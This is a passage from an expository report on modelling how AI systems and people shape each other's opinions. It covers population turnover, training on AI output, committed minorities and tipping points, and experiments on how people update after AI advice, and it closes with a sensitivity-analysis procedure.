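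Early teaching by the AI can also matter more than the rule people follow later. At *c* = 0.5 and 20% turnover, bounded confidence leaves 10% of the original variance instead of 88%, and repulsion leaves 10% instead of 123%, because the AI has already brought the newcomers with the most extreme views close enough to be influenced by it. Anchored averaging leaves 13% instead of 51%, because people become attached to opinions the AI helped to form. These figures assume that newcomers accept the AI's influence while they form their first opinions, whatever rule they follow afterwards.

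Learning from other people can also remove the benefit of turnover. If each newcomer copies a random member of the population, the variance falls as it would in a closed population. But newcomers who copy different people pass on the differences that remain, whereas an AI that gives everyone the same answer removes them.

The same problem affects the data used to train AI. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of simple language models on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each new model learned from its predecessor's output and, in some runs, from fresh human text, which corresponds to the newcomers. After twelve generations without fresh text, the training data contained 20% as many of the book's rarer words as at the start. With 10% fresh text the figure was 49%, and with 30% it was 75%. Le's formula for how much knowledge survives has the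 same form as the turnover formula.

People may repeat what an AI told them, so the text they write is not necessarily independent of AI. Le models people who can either put effort into finding out a fact for themselves or ask an AI with almost no effort. As more people ask, the AI learns from more copies and fewer original findings, so it becomes less accurate. Eventually, finding out is worth the effort again. If the effort of finding out is equivalent to 30% of the value of a correct answer and 5% of facts change per generation, the AI settles at 70% accuracy. About 12% of its training text must then come from people who found out for themselves. Le derived and simulated this result but did not test it with real users.

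*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated a similar process in which people died and were replaced. People who had learned the right behaviour for their changing environment were more likely to survive, and newcomers inherited their way of learning from the survivors. Learning from an AI that had learned from everyone was easier than learning alone, but the AI did not raise the population's average fitness in the long run.

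In both models, some people keep learning independently because wrong answers leave them worse off. That incentive may be weak or absent for questions of value, where adopting the AI's view may not lead to any noticeable mistake. The models therefore give little reason to expect independent views on these questions to survive.

### When a closed model is good enough

A closed model is a fair approximation if opinions settle much faster than the population changes. Carletti and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a small community that reaches agreement quickly, but doubtful for a large population, where agreement takes longer.

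Suppose people in the test case stay in the population for 50 years on average. If a round lasts a month, turnover preserves only about 0.5% of the original variance, so the closed model is nearly right. The share is about 5% if a round lasts a year and 41% if it lasts a decade. With yearly rounds, lowering the weight on the AI from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the share to about 34%. A closed model may also fail sooner for an online forum than for a country if the forum's users come and go more quickly.

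A closed model is less suitable for predicting whether a consensus will last. With yearly rounds and 2% turnover, it correctly predicts that most diversity disappears within a decade. But it also predicts that the resulting consensus never moves, whereas newcomers with independent opinions would move it halfway to their own average within 34 years. A prediction that a consensus will last for centuries therefore needs an assumption about how future generations form their first opinions.

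## Letting people differ and adding a committed minority

In most versions of the test case so far, everyone has put the same weight on the AI or had the same confidence bound. Real people differ in how easily an AI sways them, and some never change their minds. A model that replaces them with an average person can mispredict how much diversity survives and which opinion wins.

### When the average misleads

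If everyone in the test case has a confidence bound of 0.35, 80% of the variance remains, as it did at 0.25. If instead half of each group has a bound of 0.25 and the other half 0.45, the average is still 0.35, but only 40% of the variance remains, because half of the people at the two ends now listen to the AI.

Differences between people can also preserve diversity. If everyone has a bound of 0.45, no variance remains, but if half the people have a bound of 0.35 and the other half 0.55, 40% of the variance remains.

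Under simple averaging, differences affect where the consensus settles. People who put little weight on the AI move slowly, so their opinions keep pulling on the AI's average for longer. If person *i* puts weight βᵢ on the AI and the rest on their own current opinion, everyone converges to:

consensus = [*x*₁(0)/β₁ + … + *x*ₙ(0)/βₙ] / [1/β₁ + … + 1/βₙ]

Someone who puts half as much weight on the AI therefore has twice the influence on the consensus. If the groups at 0.1 and 0.3 put a weight of 0.3 on the AI, the middle group 0.2, and the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 only 0.1, the average weight is still 0.2, but the consensus is 0.63 instead of 0.5. The consensus would stay at 0.5 if susceptibility were unrelated to opinion, so a modeller needs to know whether the two are correlated.

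### Mixing open-minded and closed-minded people

When people talk to each other, a population with two different confidence bounds can reach agreement that neither group would reach alone. *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) simulated 1,000 people who met in pairs under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. They formed four large clusters when everyone had a bound of 0.11, and two when everyone had a bound of 0.22. When half had each bound, nearly everyone joined one central cluster, although a uniform population needs a bound of 0.27 to do so.

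Open-minded people near the centre soon move to one of the two large clusters forming on either side, while closed-minded people stay and maintain a small cluster in the middle. The open-minded people take this cluster's opinions into account, and they slowly draw the closed-minded people on both sides towards it.

This consensus is fragile. With the same starting opinions but different random meetings, the population split into two clusters, and both drifted towards 0. In a run of the Hegselmann-Krause model with 50 people, five open-minded people were enough to bring everyone to one opinion, but it was an extreme one, on the opposite side from where those five had started. *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics* (2014) also reports that a mixed population may agree on an opinion away from the centre.

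More open-mindedness doesn't always make consensus more likely. In *When open mindedness hinders consensus*, Schawe and Hernández (2020) drew each person's bound at random from a range. As they shifted the range, consensus disappeared and then returned where a population with identical bounds would have fragmented.

People also differ in how often others hear them. *Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics* (De Bruyn and Rocha, 2026) gave all 1,000 users the same confidence bound but made popular users increasingly likely to be seen. A few very popular users then attracted followers to separate positions, and two camps could persist at bounds that produced consensus when all users received equal attention. Assuming only that people differ is therefore not enough to predict whether they will agree more or less.

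### How much people differ in following an AI

A pension experiment illustrates how people differ in their responses to AI advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Seventy-seven changed nothing. The other 323 moved about halfway to the recommendation on average, but the amount varied widely, and 4% of them moved away from it.

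The average weight on the advice was 0.41, counting those who changed nothing as zero. If everyone in the test case put that weight on the AI, only 0.5% of the variance would remain after five rounds. If 19% of people never listened and the rest put a weight of 0.51 on the AI, 19% of the variance would remain permanently. The experiment can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because each person received advice only once, and someone who ignored one recommendation might accept the next.

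The revisions also contained changes that the AI hadn't suggested. On average, these changes made up nearly half of a revision's squared length. They might keep people different even while everyone moves towards the same advice, but a model with a single opinion scale can't represent them.

It is hard to predict who will be easily influenced. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether five characteristics changed how much a language model persuaded people: trust in such models, familiarity with them, seeing them as neutral, interest in politics, and the range of news people followed. None had a statistically significant effect. This gives modellers little basis for assigning weights from survey answers, though it doesn't show that everyone is equally persuadable. But Choi and colleagues found that participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better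 than the AI's revised it as much as others did, with less of the revision going toward the AI's recommendation.

### Two percent who never move

In the formula for the consensus, a person's influence grows without limit as their weight on the AI approaches zero. A committed minority is the extreme case, where that weight is zero. Suppose 2% of the population hold an opinion of 1 and never change it, while the other 98% start at the five usual opinions. The AI reports the average opinion of the whole population, including the committed 2%.

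Under simple averaging, the minority wins completely. If *m* is the average opinion of the other 98%, then:

*m*(t+1) = 0.8*m*(t) + 0.2[0.98*m*(t) + 0.02] = *m*(t) + 0.004[1 − *m*(t)]

Each round closes 0.4% of the remaining gap, so half the gap closes in about 173 rounds. That is about six months if a round lasts a day, or 173 years if a round lasts a year. A smaller minority would also win, but more slowly. With one committed person in a million, closing half the gap would take about 3.5 million rounds.

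The table shows the long-run average opinion of everyone else under three rules, with the same settings as in earlier sections.

| Rule | 2% committed | 5% committed | 25% committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anchored averaging | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Bounded confidence (bound 0.25) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Under anchored averaging, a larger minority has more influence, but it never wins completely because people keep returning to their first opinions. Under bounded confidence, a larger minority can have less influence. When 25% are committed, the AI's first report is 0.625, too far from the group at 0.3 to influence it. At 28%, the report rises just enough to influence the group at 0.9 and then pulls that group down, so the others' average falls to 0.44. The exact percentages depend on the five starting points, but under any rule with a cut-off, a minority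 that moves the AI's answer can move it too far from some people to influence them.

The committed minority's complete victory under simple averaging also requires that nobody is committed to the other side and nobody leaves. If another 1% never move from 0, the uncommitted people settle at 0.67. If newcomers with an average opinion of 0.5 replace 2% of the uncommitted people each round, the average settles at 0.58. Starnini and colleagues discuss committed people, whom they call zealots, as a source of fragmentation rather than consensus.

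### A rule with a tipping point

None of these three rules has a critical share above which a minority suddenly wins everyone over. Such thresholds come from models in which people choose between separate options. The best-known figure, about 10%, comes from Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. In their model, a person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. Each step has three parts:

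1. A randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a randomly chosen listener.
2. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep it and drop any other.
3. If not, the listener adds it to the one they have.

At the start, a committed share *p* holds A and everyone else holds B. Someone who hears A for the first time then holds both opinions. With 5% committed, the next opinion they hear is nearly always B, so they drop A. With a larger committed share, more people hold A or both opinions at any time. They voice A to others, so someone who has just heard A is more likely to hear it again before hearing B, and to keep A instead of B.

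In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the critical share is 9.79%, and the outcome changes abruptly there. According to the model's equations, when 9% are committed, 81% of the other people end up holding only B, 5% only A and the rest both. When 10% are committed, everyone ends up with A.

In a finite population, the committed minority eventually wins whatever its share, as it does under simple averaging, because chance will at some point produce a long enough run of conversations in its favour. The expected time to win grows exponentially with population size when the minority's share is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above.

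Small changes in the rule move the threshold. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) shows that it falls to about 7% if only the listener updates. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts it between 10% and 40% when people differ in how committed they are. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) models people who talk in groups and sometimes fail to adopt what they hear. In one of its simulations, with a population of 327, a single committed person (0.3%) converted everyone else.

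Xie and colleagues mention the American civil-rights movement as a historical parallel because it began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the US population. This is weak support for the model, because a group's share of the population is not the share of people who hold one opinion and never change it, and many people outside the group supported the movement.

### Experiments on conventions

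*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, people met a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

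The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. When the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. When it was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them were. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

The threshold depends on how many past rounds people take into account. Suppose participants choose whichever name they met more often in their last 12 rounds, and 25% of their partners use the new name. Each participant then has a 1.4% chance of having met the new name more often. If they remember only three rounds, the chance is 16%, so a smaller minority can start a cascade. Centola and colleagues found that a memory of 9 to 13 rounds fitted their participants well, which gives a threshold of 24.3% in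 a large population. They emphasize that 25% is not a universal value.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models in place of people. Two agents at a time chose between the letters Q and M and scored points for matching. Populations that started without a convention settled on M more often than Q, so M was the "strong" letter. In the test of committed minorities, every population began in full agreement on one letter, and committed agents then kept choosing the other. The table gives the committed share needed to overturn agreement on each letter.

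| Model playing the agents | To overturn the strong letter | To overturn the weak letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. The models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 population was twice as large as the others and its agents remembered three rounds instead of five. But within three of the four models, the two columns differ, and only the letter changed between them.

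These differences arose even though single agents showed no significant preference between the letters in their first choice. The preference appeared only after a few rounds, in how the agents responded to their records of matches and mismatches. The model of Xie and colleagues treats both opinions alike, so it can produce only one threshold. If two arbitrary letters can have thresholds of 2% and 13%, there is no reason to expect a single threshold for opinions that people care about.

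### Conventions are not beliefs

Each of these thresholds rests on an assumption about why people switch. In Xie and colleagues' model, switching carries no penalty, and a person with both opinions drops one as soon as they hear the other again. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, participants had no reason to care which name won, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Choosing between two technical terms or two greetings is similar, because the best option is whatever other people use.

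People gain much less by matching a stranger's view on whether a vaccine is safe or whether abortion is wrong. Evidence matters for vaccine safety, and changing their mind on either question may hurt someone's standing in a group. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment can make people more resistant to change. When they added a bias towards the established name to their model, the committed minority needed to be only slightly larger. But people in that version still wanted to match their partners, so it doesn't cover beliefs that people hold for other reasons.

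Even a successful minority may change what people say without changing what they believe. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 developed a shared description of an abstract shape over 40 rounds. In a group where three quarters of the members were AI agents, the humans moved towards the agents' wording, yet they agreed less with the final description than people in a group with only three agents did. A model with one number per person cannot represent the difference between adopting a phrase and agreeing with it.

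Showing that a committed 10% or 25% of users could change a society's values therefore requires both a count of those users and evidence that people choose the value in question mainly to match others.

### When an AI is a committed member

An AI acts as a committed member when its answers don't respond to what people think. A chatbot that gives the same answer to a question between updates fits this description during that time. So does the AI editor in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which works like an unseen neighbour with a fixed opinion. The AI's influence depends on how much attention people give it, rather than on its share of the group's members. In the test case, a single AI receives a fifth of everyone's attention.

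Retraining makes the AI follow people's opinions, to a degree that depends on how far each update moves it. Suppose its first report is 0.9, while people's opinions average 0.5. Under simple averaging, the first report's weight in the final consensus is β / (β + 1 − ρ), the same formula used earlier for the two islands. The table uses β = 0.2.

| Share of the old answer kept (ρ) | Final consensus |
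|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 (never retrained) | 0.90 |

An AI can also mostly follow the average opinion but have a fixed part, such as a developer's guideline that retraining doesn't change. If 90% of its answer is the current average and 10% is a constant 0.9, everyone still ends up at 0.9 under simple averaging, and half the gap to 0.9 closes in 34 rounds. Under anchored averaging, the average opinion rises only to 0.54.

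A follower AI has no opinion of its own, but it can spread those of committed people. In the test case, the 2% minority reached the others only through the AI. If those 2% wrote 20% of the training text, and the AI gave every text equal weight, half the gap would close in 17 rounds instead of 173. Counting each person once would remove this advantage, but a company can't do that if it doesn't know which accounts belong to the same person. Probine and colleagues suggest that models of opinion change could show where stubborn AI agents would have the most influence in such a campaign.

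Chen and colleagues compared committed and accommodating AI agents in groups where a third of the members were AI. They instructed the agents either to keep their own wording or to adopt their partners', or gave no such instruction. Committed agents reduced agreement in the group by 9.6% compared with uninstructed ones, but had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions relative to their influence on the vocabulary. Accommodating agents left agreement about the same and had less influence on the ideas. Commitment therefore increased the agents' influence on the ideas but weakened consensus, whereas in the averaging model everyone eventually adopts a committed member's belief.

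Agreement also varied with the number of AI agents, but the pattern does not fit a single threshold. Compared with an all-human group, agreement was 8% higher when an eighth of the members were AI, 23% lower when a third were, and slightly higher when three quarters were. The test statistics imply that there was only one group at each share, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The agents acted as a bloc without being told to, because they all ran on the same model, which made their descriptions alike from the start, and they changed their wording less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller model that couldn't keep its wording consistent, agreement in the group returned to roughly the all-human level. People were also about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. An AI account that passes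 for a human could therefore have more influence than one labeled as an AI, even if both write the same thing.

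## Narrowing the choice of rule with experiments

Predictions depend so much on the updating rule that modellers need evidence on which rule people follow. In the basic experiment, a researcher records a person's belief, shows them an estimate from another person or an AI, and records the belief again. Repeating this with estimates at many distances from the person's initial belief gives a curve of how far people move at each distance, and most of the rules predict curves of different shapes.

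### The curve that each rule predicts

Suppose the horizontal axis of a graph shows the distance between a person's belief and the estimate, and the vertical axis shows how far the belief moves towards the estimate.

- Simple averaging gives a straight line through zero. With a weight of 0.2, people move 0.02 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.10 at a distance of 0.5.
- Anchored averaging gives the same line in the first round.
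- Bayesian updating about a quantity also gives a straight line, but a steeper one for people who are less sure of their own belief. If they doubt the source, the line bends over and comes down, because a very distant estimate suggests that the source is unreliable.
- Under bounded confidence, the line rises as far as the bound and then drops to zero.
- Under repulsion, it drops below zero at large distances.
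- Identity-protective updating gives two curves, a high one for sources on the person's own side and a low one for sources on the other side.

The researcher should randomize the distance between each participant's initial belief and the estimate they see. Otherwise people with extreme beliefs will see most of the distant estimates, and they may differ from others in more than their beliefs. A control group that sees no estimate is also necessary, because someone whose first answer was unusually high by chance will tend to give a lower one the second time, which looks like influence.

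### Estimates from other people

In *Social influence and the collective dynamics of opinion formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions. Participants gave an estimate and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They then saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own. The researchers measured the distance between the two estimates as a fraction of the participant's own initial estimate, so someone who answered 100 and saw 150 was at a distance of 0.5.

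At distances below 0.3, most people kept their estimate, and many became more confident in it. Influence was strongest between 0.3 and 1.1, where most people compromised if the other person was at least as confident as they were. Above 1.1, influence weakened gradually, but most people still compromised with someone who was much more confident.

This curve rises and then falls, so it fits both a gradual confidence bound and Bayesians who doubt the source, but not a straight line or a sharp cut-off. However, the evidence for the fall is one-sided, because in practice only estimates more than twice a person's own counted as distant. An estimate can't be more than 100% below someone's own unless it is negative.

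Results from other experiments conflict on whether the distance between opinions matters at all. Starnini and colleagues describe two of them. In Chacoma and Zanette (2015), people's responses depended on the difference in confidence, not the difference in opinion. In a survey experiment on wealth redistribution by Balietti and colleagues (2021), people converged more with a peer they felt close to, as bounded confidence would predict.

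As in the pension experiment, an average may not show how individuals move. In the data of Moussaïd and colleagues, people kept their estimate 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time and adopted the other estimate 4% of the time. Those who compromised moved 40% of the way on average. The overall average weight is 0.21, almost the same as in the test case, but hardly anyone may have moved by that amount. If everyone in the test case put a weight of 0.21 on the AI, 0.9% of the variance would remain after ten rounds. If chance decided in each round who kept, compromised or adopted, in the measured proportions, about 3% would remain. If the same 53% kept their opinion every time, more than half the variance would remain permanently.

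Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated 300 rounds of updating under the rule they had measured, starting from the real answers and confidence ratings of 52 people. Most of the simulated people converged on similar answers, but those answers were not significantly related to the average first answer. A few very confident people, or a cluster of unsure people who happened to agree, could pull the others toward their answer. A model that tracks opinions but not confidence would miss the effect of the very confident people.

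### Bayesian updating or averaging in networks

Experiments with networks can test whether people recognize evidence they have already heard. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) cites work by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri and by Corazzini and colleagues as evidence on whether the averaging rule is valid. Researchers can learn different things from such an experiment depending on when they record people's beliefs.

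The earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol shows why. Ann and Carol talk only to Bob, and the three start with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. After one round, Ann's belief is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.5 under all three rules in the table. The rules' predictions differ in the second round and then become nearly the same again.

| Rule | Ann's belief after two rounds | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating, knowing the network | 0.50 | 0.50 |
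| Bayesian updating, treating every report as new | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Simple averaging with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A researcher who recorded only the final beliefs would need very precise data to tell these rules apart. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* similarly notes that when people talk repeatedly, averaging and rational learning lead to much the same long-run outcomes. The two are easy to distinguish in the paper's own model, where people act one after another, because naive learners give the earliest people too much influence.

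### An AI that contradicts a strong belief

In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants saw 160 faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21, both before and after an AI said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The AI was right for 76% of the faces. Participants were right 62% of the time before seeing its answer and 66% afterwards. They would have done better by always following the AI, but they left their answer unchanged 79% of the time.

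Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong belief. Among those who gave a probability of at most 10% and then saw "More likely Over 21", the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Among those who gave at least 90% and then saw the opposite answer, it fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. Participants with estimates closer to the middle moved about 8 points when the AI contradicted them, and those whose strong belief the AI confirmed moved less than 1 point.

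Kovach and colleagues fitted three formulas to these data. The quasi-Bayesian rule is Bayes' theorem with adjustable weights on the person's belief and the AI's answer, plus a possible leaning towards one answer. The contraction rule moves people part of the way to a fixed target. After "More likely Over 21", the fitted version is:

new belief = 0.70 × old belief + 0.30 × 0.85

This is simple averaging with an AI that always reports 0.85. Under the third formula, inertial updating, people who already lean toward the AI's answer don't move, and everyone else moves 56% of the way to 0.5. The table compares each formula's predicted movement after "More likely Over 21" with the average movement of people in the same range.

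| First belief | Participants | Bayes' theorem | Quasi-Bayesian | Contraction | Inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| 0.45 | +0.08 | +0.24 | +0.17 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| 0.95 | Less than 0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Bayes' theorem predicts that people update least when they are nearly certain, which is the opposite of the pattern in the data. The quasi-Bayesian rule captured 42% of the predictable variation, while inertial updating and the contraction rule each captured 91%. Inertial updating has one adjustable number, and the contraction rule has four.

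The result counts against a narrow confidence bound, at least for this task. Someone at 0.025 would have to move almost half the length of the scale to agree with the AI. With a bound of 0.25, people in this position should have ignored the AI, but they moved the most. The insensitive zone was among people who already agreed with it.

The version of Bayesian updating in the table assumes that people treat the AI's answer as independent of what they saw in the picture, so the evidence against Bayesian updating is narrower than it looks. Without that assumption, Bayes' theorem can explain any change from a belief strictly between 0 and 1. A participant might think, for example, that the AI would contradict an obvious impression only if it had good reason. Bayes' theorem still can't explain why participants often moved away from complete certainty. A reported 100% may not mean complete certainty,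 but the ranking of the formulas stayed the same when the economists allowed for this.

### Differences between participants

Kovach and colleagues also ran four tests on each participant's answers:

1. The participant moved towards the AI's recommendation on average.
2. Higher first beliefs led to higher final beliefs.
3. The participant moved more when the AI contradicted them more strongly.
4. There was a range of agreeing beliefs within which the participant didn't move.

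In total, 44.3% of participants passed all four tests, and another 55.2% failed exactly one. The fourth was the hardest, and 46.7% passed it. The first three were easy to pass because the researchers counted a failure only if someone clearly did the opposite. A person who never changed an answer could pass them, and 8.5% of participants never changed one.

The formula that fits the average best also doesn't fit everyone best. In a person-by-person comparison of the three formulas, the quasi-Bayesian rule fitted best for 38% of participants, more than either of the others. A more flexible version of inertial updating, in which the point where people stop moving can differ from 0.5, did better. When only that version and the quasi-Bayesian rule were compared, an estimated two thirds of participants followed the flexible version and one third followed the quasi-Bayesian rule. A model could therefore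 include both types of people.

### Similar fits, different long-run predictions

The contraction rule and inertial updating fit the data almost equally well, but they lead to very different predictions about the loop. Suppose the AI in the test case reports only whether the average opinion is above or below 0.5, and the average starts just above 0.5.

Under the contraction rule, everyone ends at 0.85. Under inertial updating, the groups at 0.1 and 0.3 rise to 0.5, and nobody else moves. This leaves 60% of the population at 0.5, 20% at 0.7 and 20% at 0.9, with 32% of the initial variance remaining. The quasi-Bayesian rule, which fits worst, also predicts consensus, at 0.95.

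The experiment couldn't test these predictions because participants saw each face only once. A second recommendation about the same face would help test them. Someone who had reached 0.6 and again read "More likely Over 21" would move to about 0.68 under the contraction rule but stay at 0.6 under inertial updating.

### Learning how far to trust an AI

People also update their beliefs about the AI itself. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Participants used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each trial, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

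The researchers first asked participants what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. From this they calculated how strongly each person held their initial belief and how far it should move in each trial under Bayes' theorem. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far, with estimates ranging from 47% to 52%. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. Under Bayes' theorem, one wrong answer should lower it by 5.5 percentage points, but a typical participant would lower it by just under 3.

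People who update in half-size steps may be slow but eventually reach the right belief, or they may correct only half of their initial error, however much evidence they see. Suppose this person instead starts out believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. After ten trials, their belief would average 73% if they were slow and 75% if they corrected only half of the error. Ten trials per task are too few to tell the two apart, but in the long run a slow learner would reach 30%, while someone who corrects only half would stop at 60%. Distinguishing slow averaging from anchoring raises the same problem.

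Trust also carried over between tasks. A final belief about the AI that was 10 points higher in one task predicted a first belief about 3 points higher in the next, although the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. In a model with several topics, the weight people give the AI on one topic may therefore depend on how well it did on another.

These results concern beliefs about an AI's accuracy, so they don't show that people update their beliefs about the topic under discussion only half as much as they should. They are most useful for models in which the weight people give the AI changes with experience.

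### From ages to values

Guessing ages differs from forming political or moral opinions in ways that could change the movement curve. Participants had no attachment to their first beliefs, which they formed in a median of four seconds. Each face had a correct age, and a more accurate answer gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus. If the AI contradicted them, they had reason to suspect a mistake. Someone who learns that an AI disagrees with them about abortion may not see that as a sign of a mistake, and changing their mind could damage their standing in a group.

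*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) used data on opinions instead of facts. In the experiment, 1,078 people in Germany rated six ways of generating electricity. Each person then read seven arguments for and seven against one of them, and rated it again. The paper compared models in which people accept all arguments equally readily with models in which they more readily accept arguments for the side they already favour. Models with some bias made better predictions for all six technologies. This supports a form of biased assimilation, although the participants read a list of arguments and did not talk to an AI.

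Conversations with an AI may still weaken political opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. Similarly, in the age experiment, contradiction had a large effect and confirmation had almost none. People can lose confidence in a view without adopting the opposite one, so a model of values may need to track confidence separately from the values themselves.

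Whether people know that they are talking to an AI may also matter more for opinions. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), which Kovach and colleagues reanalysed, people responded similarly to the same advice whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing.

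### Do small influences add up?

Models of the human-AI loop usually assume that an AI influences people a little in each round and that these influences accumulate. The eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla is a rare test of this assumption. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments changed answers by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed them by 21 points.

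Suppose a round in the test case lasts a week and an open conversation has the usual weight of 0.2. On the finer scale of attitudes, the covert arguments had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, so their weight would be about 0.0024 per week. By this rough calculation, the range of opinions would take more than five years to halve, instead of three weeks.

Small influences could still add up, since a weight of 0.0024 would produce consensus under simple averaging if people kept the same AI for decades. But the experiment is evidence against the common shortcut of measuring the effect of one persuasive conversation and applying it in every round. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot can't force its users into such conversations.

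In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) extends this doubt to persuasion studies in general. Tadepalli accepts that AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans in experiments, but argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. Gradual shifts across a whole population would be hard to detect without a comparison group, so this lack of observed persuasion is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

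### Groups that mix people and AI

Experiments on individuals leave out how people influence each other after an AI has influenced them. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, tested a way to include this. They filled a grid of 25 positions with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and rewrote it. The participants were all human, all copies of the model Grok 4 Fast, or half human and half Grok.

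The researchers scored the statements as −1, 0 or 1 and used their variance to measure polarization. The final variance was 0.45 in the human network, 0.20 in the mixed network and 0.36 on average across 21 AI-only runs. The human and mixed networks each ran only once. The reported uncertainty for the AI-only average implies that single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3, so the 0.25 gap between the human and mixed networks could easily be due to chance.

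The design also measured people's guesses about what the group would agree with, rather than changes in their own beliefs. Participants chose the statement they thought the group would accept, and each took part only once, so the experiment could not track how anyone's opinion changed. When the researchers asked the AI agents for their own opinion instead, final polarization rose from 0.36 to 0.57. With repeated runs and questions about people's own beliefs, the same grid could test predictions about the loop directly.

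### Which rules remain plausible

For factual questions, the evidence favours rules in which people usually keep their belief but move substantially when a confident or credible source contradicts them. Inertial updating and the contraction rule both fit, and a quasi-Bayesian rule remains reasonable for perhaps a third of people. A narrow confidence bound looks unlikely, though estimates may gradually lose influence as they start to seem absurd. Automatic repulsion also looks unlikely, given the results of Takács and colleagues.

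More rules remain plausible for values. Simple averaging with a large, constant weight on the AI is hard to defend after the eight-week experiment, but anchored averaging, biased assimilation and a gradual confidence bound are all still plausible. Identity-protective updating is most plausible when people see the AI as partisan. The experiments don't justify choosing just one of these rules, and the choice can reverse the prediction, because anchored averaging reduces the variance in the test case and biased assimilation increases it.

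## Measuring how much each assumption matters

The experiments leave several updating rules open, and turnover, early teaching by an AI and differences between people add more uncertainty. A modeller can use global sensitivity analysis, which means running many plausible versions of the model and measuring how much of the variation in the outcome comes from each assumption. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish this from uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the predictions vary but does not identify which assumptions cause the variation.

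### The procedure

Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, propose a six-step protocol for models that simulate individuals. A similar procedure for the human-AI loop has seven steps:

1. List the assumptions, including those that aren't numbers, such as the updating rule.
2. Set a plausible range for each number, list the plausible alternatives for each rule, and decide how much weight each alternative gets.
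3. Choose an outcome and the time at which to measure it.
4. Choose which combinations of assumptions to run. If there are too many to run them all, take a sample.
5. If the model involves chance, run each combination many times and average the results.
6. Divide the variation in the outcome among the assumptions.
7. Look for combinations in which an assumption has the opposite of its usual effect.

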